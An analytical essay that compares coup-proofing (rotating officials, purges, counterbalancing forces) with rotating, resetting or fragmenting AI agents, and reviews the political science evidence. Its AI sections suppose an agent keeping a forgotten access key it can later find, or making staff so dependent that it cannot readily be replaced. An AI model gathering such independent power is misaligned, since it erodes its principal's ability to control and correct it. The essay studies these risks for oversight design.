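# Can rotating, resetting or fragmenting AI agents stop them accumulating independent power?

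## Coup-proofing, AI agents and independent power

In the study of government, the guardianship dilemma is that a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove that ruler. A state with enemies needs an army with weapons, money and competent officers, all of which would also help the army seize the capital. Julius Caesar, for example, took command in Gaul in 58 BC. Over nearly nine years of campaigning, his soldiers came to look to him, not the Senate, for plunder and promotion. When the Senate ordered him to give up the command in January 49 BC, he marched into Italy instead, and his legions followed.

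Rulers who feared coups have long moved their commanders around and split up their armies, and political scientists have studied the results. Companies that run AI agents now face a roughly similar problem. An agent needs access to accounts, money and people to do useful work, and the same access would let it act against the company. It isn't obvious that the lessons carry over to software, which its operators can copy, erase and restart at will.

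### The dilemma and the measures against it

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, wrote the problem down as a small game between a ruler and a general. The ruler picks a general of competence θ and hands over military resources m. Against an opponent with resources n, the general wins with probability

θm / (θm + n)

The same formula gives the general's chance of beating a foreign enemy and of beating the ruler's own defences. Suppose θ is 1 and the enemy and the palace guard each have resources of 1. With m = 1, the general has an even chance against either. Tripling m raises both chances to three in four. Making the general more competent also raises both.

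McMahon and Slantchev argue that the usual account of the guardianship dilemma is too pessimistic. A general who seizes power must then face the same enemy, so a grave threat that everyone can see is a reason to stay loyal. In their model, the problem arises because the general often knows better than the ruler how serious the threat is. A ruler who misjudges it ends up with an army too weak for the war or strong enough to endanger the ruler. A company that can't judge how much access an AI agent needs for a job is in a similar position. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) adds that an army can also betray a ruler without staging a coup, by refusing to fight off an uprising.

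Coup-proofing is "the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup" (Quinlivan, 1999). *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan's study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, found the same elements in all three countries. The regimes filled critical posts through family, ethnic and religious ties. They built a second armed force alongside the regular army and set up several security agencies that watched the army and one another. They also encouraged technical expertise in the regular military and funded all of these measures.

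Scholars disagree about what counts as coup-proofing. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, limits the term to measures that reduce an army's ability to carry out a coup, and excludes buying officers' loyalty because a richer army is also better equipped to take over. Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing*, agrees with Sudduth but notes that other researchers also include pay and privileges. In this wider sense, coup-proofing means arranging armed forces so that their members are less able or less willing to overthrow the ruler. The wider sense is more useful for a comparison with AI, where ability and willingness are quite sharply distinct.

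Sudduth's list of measures includes purges, frequent rotation of commanders, rival and parallel forces, and limits on communication and joint training between branches. Rotation and counterbalancing are the most relevant here. A commander who leaves after a year has had little chance to win over the troops, and the next one starts again with strangers. Counterbalancing means keeping armed bodies outside the regular army's command so that each can resist the other. According to Jin, these extra forces are supposed to make a plot harder to coordinate, monitor the army, and have their own institutional interests to defend if a coup begins. Whether counterbalancing works is disputed.

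### The parts of an AI agent

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files, use websites, or hand work to other agents.

Suppose a company has such an agent spend six months managing its cloud accounts, which the company uses to rent computers and storage over the internet. The agent starts servers when traffic rises and shuts down idle ones. It pays the invoices, gives new employees access, and writes to the provider's sales staff about discounts.

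No part of the system corresponds to a single worker at one desk for half a year. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates the model, the software around the model (the "harness"), the environment the system acts on, and the user or institution that delegates the authority. Here the environment is the set of cloud accounts. The company delegates the authority and is the agent's principal, which means the person or body on whose behalf an officer or an AI agent acts. The harness feeds text to the model, carries out the commands the model produces, and handles the passwords.

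A model's behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers learned in training that ordinary use does not change. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so at this level the AI managing the company's servers is the same one that is helping a student elsewhere with an essay. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what should count as one AI mind, considers a view that character also belongs at this level, since the traits are part of the model and appear in one running copy after another.

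An instance is one of those running copies, with its own context and task. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) tie an instance to a context window and a user in *IDs for AI Systems*, which makes it roughly one chat session. They add that separate instances don't affect each other unless they interact or act on something in common, such as the same user's bank account. The company in the example might use hundreds of instances in six months, with a new one each night to check the bills, one for each new employee and a few for emergencies.

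Context is the text that an instance can see while it works, including its instructions, the messages so far and the output of its commands. Its maximum size is too small for six months of logs and invoices, and it is lost when the instance ends unless the harness saves it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) explains that on long tasks the harness condenses older history into summaries to make it fit, and that a summary can record the progress of the work but omit a prohibition. For example, it might say that forty databases have been moved and twelve remain, but leave out the instruction never to touch payroll.

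That leaves persistent state, which is everything that outlives an instance and can shape or authorize later action. In the example, it would include a file of notes, a job that runs every Sunday night, and the agent's credentials, which are keys, tokens or permissions that let their holder use an account or service. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines an "always-on" agent by persistence rather than running time. An agent that runs once a day qualifies if it acts on what earlier runs left behind, while one that runs around the clock but wipes everything between requests does not.

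The persistent state certainly lasted the full six months at the company. The weights may have too, if the vendor didn't swap in a newer model, but no instance did. If anything in this system resembles Caesar's nine years in Gaul, it is most likely to be found in the persistent state.

### What counts as independent power

Independent power means resources, credentials or relationships that an agent can use against its principal's wishes and that the principal cannot readily take back. A principal can readily take something back only if it knows the thing exists, can withdraw it before the agent could do much damage with it, and can tolerate the consequences of withdrawing it. An agent can hold independent power without any plan to get it or use it.

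This is a much lower bar than "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control scenario" only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A company can be very far from such a scenario and still have an agent with some independent power.

An agent that may spend $2 million a month has plenty of power in the everyday sense, but that power isn't independent, because the finance department must approve every large payment and can cancel the agent's card in a minute. Even $500 would be independent power if the agent had moved it into an account that the company doesn't control.

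A forgotten access key gives agents independent power, even if nobody intended it. In the third week, an instance creates a key to copy files between two accounts, then ends once the copying is done. The key still works and a line in the notes file records where it is, but nobody at the company remembers it. Ding and colleagues describe the same hazard, in which a cached credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse. Someone who knew to look for the key could delete it in seconds.

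*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) rates revoking access as harder for agents than for departing employees, and its list of events that should trigger revocation suggests why. An employee's last day is one obvious time to revoke access. For an agent, the time might be when a task finishes, the prompt or model changes, a tool is removed, a credential leaks or someone tampers with its memory. The line in the notes file matters too. If no later instance could find the key, it would be an ordinary security hole that an attacker could use but the agent could not.

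The hardest case is when the staff cannot do the job without the agent. By the sixth month, the engineers who used to run the accounts have moved to other work, and the layout of the servers reflects thousands of small choices that no person followed. The company can still cancel every credential in a minute, but its website would go down and nobody on the payroll could bring it back. So the company accepts decisions it dislikes. The agent has broken no rule and every permission is on file, yet the company can't readily take the power back.

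Not everyone would group the helpless staff with a stray key. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a distinction from the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Loss of control is passive when people hand important decisions to AI systems out of trust or competitive pressure, and active when the systems behave in ways that get around or oppose human oversight. The paper covers only the active kind, which would exclude the helpless staff.

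*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) would include these cases. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it. That is a fair point, but if the AI gained nothing, there is no power to take back from it. The test is whether the company depends on this agent or on agents in general. If a rival product could read the same accounts and quickly take over, the company has lost a skill, but the present agent has no power over it. If the layout of the accounts can be understood only from this agent's notes, the agent does have power over the company, and the case counts.

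### Rotating, resetting and fragmenting

Rotation limits how long one holder keeps a post, by moving or replacing the holder. The company could end each long-running instance after two weeks and start another, or switch to a different vendor's model every quarter. The military counterpart is the frequent rotation of commanders. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) applies rotation to groups of colluding agents, which operators can re-seed, retrain on fresh data, move to other tasks, or give different model versions and different partners to deal with. Security engineers use "rotating" differently, to mean replacing credentials while the holder stays the same. Replacing an agent may well leave its old credentials working.

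Resetting means erasing some or all of an agent's context and persistent state. Armies have no exact equivalent, because a ruler can't erase a general's memory and keep the general in the post. The closest is a purge, in which the ruler removes an officer along with the aides and contacts who made the officer dangerous. This comparison makes resetting look slightly more effective than it is, because a purge also removes the officer's ambitions. A reset leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model keeps whatever tendencies it had before.

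Fragmenting means dividing work and authority among instances that the operator keeps apart or sets to check one another. One instance might hold the spending authority, another might create accounts, and another might read the logs of both. This corresponds to counterbalancing and to the limits on contact between branches in Sudduth's list. The comparison is loose because three instances of one model have the same weights, whereas a presidential guard and an army have different officers with different careers to protect. The instances also work on the same cloud accounts, and by Chan and colleagues' definition a shared account is enough for one instance to affect another. Using models from different developers would make fragmenting closer to military counterbalancing.

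Resetting, fragmenting or rotating AI agents changes what they are able to do. Rotation can also change how willing the agent is to misuse its access, if a different model takes over. Otherwise, training is the main way to reduce that willingness, much as rulers use pay and privileges to make officers less willing to rebel.

Whether any of these measures is worth using depends on whether it reduces the power that has built up and what drawbacks it has. To assess the change in power, the company would check four things before and after using the measure: how many working keys the agent can reach, which scheduled jobs still run, how much money the agent could move before anyone noticed, and how many days the staff would need before they could run the accounts unaided. A measure could wipe the agent's entire context and leave all four unchanged.

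Rotating or resetting an agent loses whatever it did better because it had been there a while. A fresh instance may not know why an odd-looking server exists, and may shut it down. Coup-proofing likewise causes rulers to lose battles. A state can eliminate the army's power entirely by having no army, as McMahon and Slantchev note that Costa Rica does. The company can do the same to the agent by withdrawing all of its access, but then the agent can't start a server.

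## Evidence on rotating officers and officials

A ruler can replace a commander or other official through a reshuffle, which moves that person to another post within the ruling group, or a dismissal, which removes them from the group. Recent evidence suggests that researchers should separate the two, which they have often lumped together, because rulers who reshuffle a lot tend to last longer, while rulers who dismiss a lot tend to fall sooner.

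### How rotation is meant to work

A governor who runs a province for ten years builds a personal network there. Lower officials owe their jobs to the governor, businesses know whom to pay, and the local garrison gets used to one person's orders. Moving the governor separates this network from its leader. China's imperial dynasties barred civil servants from working in their home province and usually moved them every three years, according to *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* (Zeng, 2017). In Zaire, the dictator Mobutu moved faster, appointing eight regional commissioners in January 1967 and replacing five of them that August, according to *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026).

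Rotation also makes much of what officials have learned useless, and this is partly deliberate. A long-serving interior minister knows which police chiefs are competent and which will do favors. That knowledge helps the minister both govern and plot, but little of it applies after a move to the ministry of agriculture. The economist Gordon Tullock, whom Baturo and Olar quote, wrote that a dictator may move officials out of jobs that suit them "simply because it is safer for him".

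The other supposed benefit of rotation is that successors inspect their predecessors' work, which can help even if nobody loses any power. Herbert Kaufman's 1967 study of the US Forest Service, which Zeng cites, found that a ranger could hide bad practices from superiors but not from the next ranger. The successor had a good reason to report them, since anyone who kept quiet would soon share the blame. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) found that the effect can begin before the handover. At a bank that routinely reassigned its loan officers, those who expected a move wrote more accurate reports, with more bad news about their borrowers, because admitting to a bad loan did less harm to a career than having a successor find it.

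Both examples depend on a boss who reads the reports and a successor who has nothing to gain from a cover-up. Zeng looked for similar benefits in China, where the Communist Party moves senior officials between provinces partly to fight corruption. A standing committee of 10 to 15 people runs each province. Zeng counted members as outsiders if they had spent more of their career outside the province than inside it. The average share of outsiders reached 50% in 2011, and it varied by province, from about 20% in Shanghai and Liaoning to 62% in Hainan. Outsiders should be less tied to local networks, and they have no local past to cover up, so provinces with more of them should punish more corrupt officials.

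In data on 31 provinces from 1998 to 2013, the share of outsiders had no statistically significant effect on how many senior officials the Party disciplined or prosecutors investigated. Signals from Beijing mattered more. The Party's central discipline commission issues a communiqué at the start of each year, and Zeng used its length to measure how seriously the leadership took corruption that year. Going from a communiqué of average length to the longest one was associated with 0.39 more senior officials disciplined per 10,000 public employees, compared with an average of about 4.5.

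This counts against the inspection argument, though perhaps not heavily. Zeng thinks provincial leaders had little freedom to set the pace of investigations in such a centralized system, whatever their background. Outsiders may also join the local network before Beijing moves them on. The number of officials punished is an awkward measure of success, because rotation that prevented corruption would leave fewer people to punish. Zeng tried to allow for this by using rough proxies for actual corruption, such as revenue from land sales. The study doesn't measure whether rotated officials built up less power of their own.

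### Bausch's model and experiment

Besides losing money to corrupt officials, a ruler risks being overthrown by a general. In *Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies*, Bausch (2018) modeled a leader who must choose a general to fight a war. The chosen general gains experience, even in defeat, and becomes more likely to win the next war but also more likely to succeed in a coup. The leader therefore has a reason to rotate the command.

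McMahon and Slantchev's formula for a general's chance of winning, θm / (θm + n), shows the trade-off. Suppose the two sides' resources, m and n, are both 1, every general starts with a competence θ of 1, and each campaign adds 0.5. After one campaign, a general has a 60% chance of winning the next. A second campaign under the same general raises that chance to 67%, whether the opponent is a foreign army or the palace guard. If the leader instead appoints a newcomer for the second campaign, the army's chance of winning it falls from 60% to 50%, but the leader ends up with two generals at 60% rather than one at 67%.

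In Bausch's model, leaders who could lose office to a general sometimes pick the newcomer over the veteran, whom they would always pick if they faced no such risk. In a companion model about loyalty, leaders similarly pass over the ablest general for a less able one who is less likely to rebel. Everyone in Bausch's models agrees about the foreign threat, unlike in McMahon and Slantchev's, yet leaders still give up some military strength.

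Bausch then had people play the game in a laboratory. Each group fought a war every round, with one member as leader and others as generals. In some groups the generals could attempt a coup, in others the members elected their leader, and in the rest the leader never changed. Leaders who could face a coup were more likely than the others to rotate their commanders and to choose loyal ones. The rules made this effect harder to find, because with a war every round a bad choice of general always put the leader's own winnings at risk, and a leader who lost office in a coup still kept the earnings from the war.

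The threat of coups affected choices even when the strongest general belonged to the leader's own faction, so that the leader didn't have to choose between ability and loyalty. Leaders in the other two treatments chose that general nearly every time. Leaders who faced coups did so 92.4% of the time, apparently because some of those generals had already tried a coup and lost the leader's trust. Fear of a coup did not explain every inefficient choice. In one comparison, elected leaders made 21 inefficient choices, six of them by one participant. Without that participant, elected leaders made the best choice 92% of the time.

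Participants' decisions to attempt a coup in the experiment had little to do with their chance of success, which fits poorly with the theory that rotation deters coups by keeping generals weak. Leaders behaved as if experienced generals were more dangerous, and perhaps they were, since a coup by a strong general would succeed more often. The experiment is good evidence that people in a ruler's position will give something up to rotate their generals, but much weaker evidence that rotation makes them safer.

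### Reshuffles and dismissals in autocratic cabinets

Baturo and Olar tested whether dismissing or reshuffling cabinet members helps autocrats stay in office. They followed 402 leaders of 206 autocratic regimes in 109 countries from 1967 to 2020, using yearly lists of cabinet members that contained 25,745 people. For each year, they calculated the share of the cabinet that the ruler had dismissed and the share that the ruler had reshuffled, then estimated how each affected the ruler's chance of losing office.

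Baturo and Olar counted ministers as dismissed if they left the cabinet and never came back, and as reshuffled if they took a different post. They also counted ministers who returned after a gap as reshuffled, assuming they had held some other job in the meantime. This led to some odd classifications, such as counting Zaire's foreign minister Nguza Karl-i-Bond as reshuffled even though he was sentenced to death in 1977 before returning to the post by 1979. The rule could also overstate how often long-serving rulers reshuffled ministers, since they had more years to bring people back. But the main results held when Baturo and Olar counted every exit as a dismissal.

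On average, autocrats dismissed 22% of the cabinet each year and reshuffled 18%. Those who lasted more than ten years dismissed 18% and reshuffled 20%, while those who fell sooner dismissed 32% and reshuffled 18%. Before any adjustment, then, long-lived rulers differed mainly in dismissing fewer cabinet members, and they reshuffled only slightly more.

The effect of reshuffles is clearer when the estimates control for other factors that affect survival, including the ruler's age and time in office, the country's wealth, the type of regime, protests and failed coups. The table shows the estimated changes as each rate rises from its lowest value to its highest.

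| Outcome | More dismissals | More reshuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler's chance of losing office in a year | Rises from 6.5% to 23.5% | Falls from 12% to 4% |
| Chance of a coup attempt | Rises by about 4.5 percentage points | No statistically significant change |
| GDP per person | Falls by about 8% | No statistically significant change |

These numbers look large partly because they compare extremes, such as reshuffling nobody and reshuffling everybody, and no ruler goes from one to the other. If a ruler has a 10% chance of losing office each year, then by the same estimates, reshuffling an extra tenth of the cabinet every year would cut that chance to about 8.8%, and dismissing an extra tenth would raise it to about 11.5%. Over ten years, the chance of still being in office would be 40% with the extra reshuffles and 29% with the extra dismissals, compared with 35% otherwise. These differences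 are real, but too small to save a ruler with serious problems elsewhere.

Baturo and Olar offer two reasons why dismissals backfire. First, ministers who see colleagues dismissed start to expect the same, and may try to overthrow the leader before it happens. In July 2023, President Bazoum of Niger decided to dismiss the head of the presidential guard, Abdourahamane Tchiani, who overthrew him two days later. In Angola, President Neto dismissed the interior minister, Nito Alves, in 1976, but the ruling party left Alves in its top ranks for months. Alves used the time to organize other worried officials and launched a coup, which failed only because Cuban troops intervened. Second, frightened ministers avoid any decision that might go wrong, so policy stalls and the economy suffers. The rise in coup attempts and the fall in GDP fit these two explanations fairly well.

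Reshuffles are also supposed to reassure officials that they will stay in the ruling group, and to move them on before they can build a following. Alexander Lukashenko, who has ruled Belarus since 1994, is the paper's leading example. Of the eight people who ran his security police, the KGB, between 1994 and 2020, only one retired. The others became ambassadors, heads of state companies, secretaries of the Security Council and, in one case, defense minister. During the mass protests of 2020, hardly any senior officials deserted him.

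Baturo and Olar could not test either explanation directly. They could not observe whether reshuffles reassured anyone, and they had no way to measure whether reshuffles broke up power bases, because no data exist on what thousands of ministers each controlled, including patronage and resources. The coup result in the table is also a problem for the second explanation, since taking away the means to rebel should reduce coup attempts, and there was no clear drop. Perhaps reshuffles make coups fail without discouraging attempts, or protect rulers against losing office in other ways. Baturo and Olar did find that reshuffles helped most after a failed coup, when breaking up a network of plotters would matter most.

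If reshuffles work by separating officials from their power bases, an operator might get the same benefit by moving AI agents between jobs. But if they work because officials feel secure in their careers, the benefit depends on how they feel about being moved, and it is far from clear that AI instances react to replacement as officials do.

The link between reshuffles and survival may not be causal. Rulers weren't assigned personnel policies at random, and Baturo and Olar accept that their data can't settle the matter. One obvious concern is that rulers who are already secure can treat officials more gently. But Baturo and Olar found no sign that a ruler's time in office predicted the rate of either policy, and their results held when they compared rulers within the same country. Neither policy predicted whether a ruler would die of natural causes, as one would expect if the estimates didn't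 just reflect some hidden difference between rulers. These checks don't rule out the possibility that some rulers dismiss people because they sense they are losing power, for reasons that don't appear in the data.

The cabinet lists also don't show why ministers left. A minister who leaves to become an ambassador counts as dismissed, but may still be a loyal and well-paid member of the regime. Baturo and Olar therefore also studied the politburos of communist states, the small committees that held the real power there, because they knew why each member had left. Dismissals were again associated with a higher chance that the leader would fall, by up to 40 percentage points. But the data covered only 34 falls and 25 officials whose moves counted as reshuffles, so we can learn almost nothing from them about reshuffling.

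Baturo and Olar studied Russia under Vladimir Putin in detail, using monthly records of more than 500 top officials, including many outside the cabinet. The group had 150 to 170 members at any time and averaged about twelve reshuffles and seven exits, mostly retirements, a year. Sergey Naryshkin, for example, moved between the presidential administration, the cabinet, parliament and the foreign intelligence service. Putin's long rule fits the theory, but Baturo and Olar chose a ruler who had already lasted, so the case is better as an illustration than as a test.

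Among all the authoritarian regimes that existed between 1968 and 2010, regimes and leaders generally lasted longer when elite rotation was low. "Elite rotation" here means changes in who belongs to the ruling coalition, with new people coming in and potential opponents going out. A ruler could swap every minister's portfolio once a year without any elite rotation in this sense. Elite rotation is much closer to dismissal than to reshuffling, and Baturo and Olar also found that rulers do better with less dismissal. The two results therefore probably agree, though they would conflict if "rotation" meant reshuffling.

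### Removing people who are already powerful

Rulers keep dismissing officers and officials despite the risks. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that they tend to purge when the danger of a coup is temporarily low. The usual view is that rulers purge when they are frightened, but the victims can see the purge coming, and if they are strong enough to frighten the ruler, they are strong enough to respond.

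Trying to remove or weaken an army commander can provoke a coup. In 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf. Although Musharraf was abroad at the time, his supporters in the army refused to obey the new chief. Within 17 hours they had seized the main state buildings and arrested both Sharif and the new chief. Uganda's president, Milton Obote, tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, in 1971 and lost his office to him.

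Sudduth's model has two periods. In the first, the officers would succeed in a coup with probability p₁. In the second, that chance would be p₂ if the ruler did nothing, but a purge of size c reduces it to

p₂ / (1 + c)

The purge takes time to work, because officers keep their friends in the ranks for a while after losing their posts. So the officers can still strike in the first period at full strength. They will hold off only if waiting leaves them at least as strong as they are now, which means the largest purge they will tolerate is

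c = p₂ / p₁ − 1

A ruler can safely use a purge to stop weak officers from becoming strong, but not to weaken officers who are already strong. Suppose the officers have a 20% chance of a successful coup today and would have a 50% chance next year. The ruler can safely carry out a purge of size 1.5, which brings next year's chance down to 20%. The officers gain nothing by staging a coup early, so they accept the purge. If they already have a 50% chance today, the formula gives a safe purge size of zero, and even a small purge would provoke a coup.

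On this account, rulers have the best opportunity to purge officers just after taking power in a coup, when few people are ready to support another one. Sudduth tested this with data on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, and found that rulers who had recently taken power in a coup were more likely to purge their officers. New rulers also have more old rivals in place and more supporters waiting for jobs, which may explain part of this pattern.

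Baturo and Olar found that dismissals go with a higher risk of the ruler losing office, the opposite of what we would expect if rulers dismissed people only when it was safe. Their data cover ministers, while Sudduth's cover officers and security chiefs, and rulers may be more careful with people who command troops. Many rulers probably also misjudge when it is safe, as Sharif did. Baturo and Olar stress that autocrats often act on threats that are mainly imagined, and that they also dismiss people for ordinary reasons such as old age or a whim.

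For a company with an AI agent, the lesson from Sudduth is mostly about when to replace it. Doing so is easy in the first month but may be very hard by the sixth, when the staff can no longer run the cloud accounts without the agent.

### Ministers and field commanders

Most of this evidence concerns ministers and civilian officials rather than field commanders, which is a serious limitation because the guardianship dilemma is about people who command soldiers. A finance minister with a large following still needs someone else's troops to seize power. Bausch's study is more relevant, but its generals were laboratory participants. The KGB chiefs whom Lukashenko reshuffled did have armed men at their disposal, and Baturo and Olar checked that military purges were not driving their results, but their main estimates are for cabinets.

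Rotating civilian officials may do little to protect a ruler from soldiers. Haile Selassie, the last emperor of Ethiopia, was well known for shuffling his officials. Baturo and Olar cite Josef Woldense's 2018 study of the practice for the view that reshuffles help a ruler limit the damage after a coup. Haile Selassie survived a coup attempt in 1960, led by the commander of his Imperial Guard. In 1974, he was deposed by a committee made up largely of junior officers and ordinary soldiers, who ranked too low for a reshuffle at court to affect them.

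The best records on officers don't show whether moving them to new posts works differently from dismissing them. *Purging Militaries* describes a dataset of 1,007 purges of military officers, other security chiefs and the ministers in charge of them in dictatorships between 1965 and 2005. In most regions, about a quarter of autocracies had at least one such purge in any given year. The dataset records whether a purge was violent and how senior its targets were, but it puts dismissing, demoting and replacing an officer in the same nonviolent category. A general sent to command a different division could therefore be recorded in the same way as one who was dismissed. For ministers, that distinction separated the rulers who lasted from those who fell. Rulers have the most reason to care about it in their armies, but whether it also matters for generals is still unknown.

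## Evidence on counterbalancing armed forces

Counterbalancing, unlike rotation, leaves commanders in place and uses another armed force to block them. The best evidence suggests it makes coups less likely to succeed but doesn't stop soldiers from attempting them. Creating a new force may even provoke an attempt.

### How a rival force could stop a coup

A presidential guard outside the army's command makes it harder for plotters to coordinate. Suppose a general wants to seize the presidential palace, which is protected by a guard of 2,000 soldiers. The general wants to know whether the guard will help, stand aside or fight. Officers in the same army can meet often without raising suspicion, but a general who keeps visiting the guard's commander will attract attention. The general must either risk asking or act without knowing.

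The guard can also fight a coup to protect its soldiers' jobs, even if they have no great affection for the president. A new military government would see the guard as a threat, since the ousted president might use it to return to power, and would probably disband it or hand it over to the army.

If rival forces mainly blocked coordination, many plots would never get past planning, so there would be fewer attempts. If they mainly gave some soldiers a reason to resist, there might be just as many attempts, but more would fail.

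*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, but that attempts were no less frequent. De Bruin also examined sixteen attempts in detail, twelve of which failed. In these cases, resistance or the threat of it mattered much more than trouble coordinating, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book. Jin gives a more recent example from Gabon, where interior troops and national police, normally under the interior minister, played a crucial part in defeating a lieutenant's coup attempt in 2019.

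De Bruin's dataset covers 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. It records who supervised each force, how it was staffed and equipped, and where it was deployed, drawing on more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). Location matters because a border guard 500 miles away can't defend the palace. The dataset counts a military unit as a counterweight only if it is outside the army's chain of command and within 60 miles of the capital.

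The dataset also includes rulers who fell, whereas many earlier studies, including Quinlivan's, covered only rulers who had counterbalanced their armies and survived. Such studies are good evidence of how counterbalancing is done, but not of whether it was the reason those rulers survived.

Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, a dissertation covering 151 states from 1962 to 2008, gives an idea of how large the effect might be. About half of all coup attempts succeed: 227 of the 457 worldwide between 1950 and 2010. Powell first estimated the chance of an attempt in a given year, then the chance that an attempt would succeed. Three measures of counterbalancing had no statistically significant effect on attempts, but all three were associated with less success:

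- When paramilitary forces made up a larger share of all armed personnel, the chance of success fell by 31%.
- On an index combining the number of rival forces with their size, it fell from 69% to 36%.
- When a country had more separate forces able to fight on the ground, it fell from 77% to 22%.

The first two figures compare a country at the 20th percentile of the measure with one at the 80th. The effects are large, but we should treat the exact numbers with caution because they vary so much between measures.

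Zaire under Mobutu is Powell's leading example. Mobutu first tried to build a professional army, then grew afraid of it. By 1980, Zaire ranked in the top tenth of countries on two of the measures, with a Special Presidential Division, a Civil Guard and several other units to protect the regime. An analyst at the US Army War College wrote in 1996 that these forces had kept coup attempts from succeeding but had not prevented them. Powell points out that some of these "attempts" were only plots that nobody acted on.

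### Why soldiers still try

It is odd that a measure that makes coups fail doesn't deter them. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D’État?*, write the expected value of a coup to its plotters as

p × B + (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance of success, B is what the plotters gain if they succeed, and C is the (negative) payoff if they fail. They should act if this is worth more to them than doing nothing.

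Suppose success is worth 10 to coup plotters, failure −10 and doing nothing 0. With a 69% chance of success, a coup attempt has an expected value of 3.8, so they go ahead. With a 36% chance, the expected value is −2.8, so they should do nothing.

De Bruin's explanation is that counterbalancing makes officers resentful, because they see money and status going to a rival force. Doing nothing then becomes worse for them. If doing nothing is now worth −4, a coup worth −2.8 is again the better choice, even though counterbalancing has made it less likely to succeed.

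Powell's results on military spending fit this explanation quite well. The yearly chance of a coup attempt was 3.3% in countries at the 20th percentile of spending per soldier and 1.9% in those at the 80th. Better pay and equipment give soldiers more reason not to attempt a coup. In Powell's data, the number of attempts depended on how well the ruler treated the soldiers, while the structure of the armed forces affected only whether attempts succeeded.

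Plotters may also misjudge their chances. Forking Paths' *Why the Russian Coup Plot Failed* notes that because plots depend on secrecy, plotters can't sound out other officers and must make every important decision with very poor information. Even a guard that would certainly fight won't deter plotters who expect it to stand aside.

### The risks of creating a new force

De Bruin found that a coup attempt was more likely in the year after a ruler created a new security force. The risk seems to depend on the type of force. New popular militias and intelligence services were associated with a higher risk, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant association with coup attempts.

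De Bruin also compared four rulers who created new forces in the 1960s and early 1970s. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba set up paramilitary police and stayed in power. Modibo Keita in Mali built up a popular militia, and soldiers overthrew him in 1968. Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana created a presidential guard and fell to a coup in 1966. Ghana complicates any simple rule about which forces are safe, because new presidential guards carried no significant extra risk in the wider data.

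New forces may not cause the extra attempts. A ruler who hears rumors of a plot has good reason to create a guard, and if the rumors are true, an attempt may well follow with or without the guard. De Bruin thinks new forces do provoke coups, but acknowledges that the data can't rule out this alternative. The difference between types of force is slight evidence against the alternative, because a frightened ruler would presumably want a presidential guard at least as much as a village militia. But this evidence isn't decisive, because rulers may choose different forces for different threats.

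Even a failed coup attempt can be disastrous for the country. Coup attempts rarely lead to civil war, but De Bruin found that they are more likely to when there is an armed counterweight. A force that can resist a coup can also keep fighting after the first day. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but an attempt in 1965 turned into a civil war. This risk adds to the harm that counterbalancing does to the army's performance in foreign wars.

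### Why the studies disagree

Other researchers have reached different conclusions, particularly about coup attempts. Powell himself reported in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) that counterbalancing deters coup activity. Böhmelt and Pilster argued in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (2015) that its effect depends on how evenly matched the forces are. The table compares these results with those of De Bruin, Gassebner and colleagues, and Jin.

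| Study | What it measured | Coup attempts | Coup success |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bruin | Forces outside army command that could oppose a coup | No reduction | Less likely |
| Powell's dissertation | Paramilitary share, number of ground forces, and a combined index | No significant effect | Less likely |
| Powell's article | Number of ground forces | No significant effect | No significant effect |
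| Powell's article | Presence of paramilitary forces | Fewer | Less likely |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Division of the military into rival organizations | Fewer up to about two equal forces, then more | No robust effect |
| Gassebner and colleagues | Various features of the military, among 66 factors | No robust effect | Not studied |
| Jin | Index of 16 signs of coup-proofing | Fewer | Less likely, but not after further controls |

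Powell published two works with conflicting results in the same year, which suggests that small choices about data and measurement have a big effect. One such choice is whether to count forces or compare their strength. Kenya and Togo each had one paramilitary force able to fight on the ground, so they look the same in a simple count. But Togo's force had 750 members and was less than a tenth the size of the army, while Kenya's was a quarter the size of the army and, by some accounts, able to crush it.

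The data are also patchy. Much of the older work relies on *The Military Balance*, a yearly survey of the world's armed forces, whose early editions left out many countries with fewer than 5,000 soldiers. Many of these were in Africa, where coups were common. In one widely used index, three quarters of the values were estimated from known years on either side. When Powell tested that index, missing data excluded 49 countries and over 71% of the observations. De Bruin's dataset was partly an attempt to fix such problems, which is one reason to give its results more weight.

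Using data from 1975 to 1999, Böhmelt and Pilster found that dividing the military lowered the risk of a coup attempt until there were about two equally strong organizations, after which the risk rose again. A study that tests only for a linear effect could easily miss this pattern, because the two effects could cancel out if its sample includes countries on both sides of that point. This might explain some of the null results for attempts, but not why coups were less likely to succeed in De Bruin's data, since Böhmelt and Pilster found no robust pattern for success.

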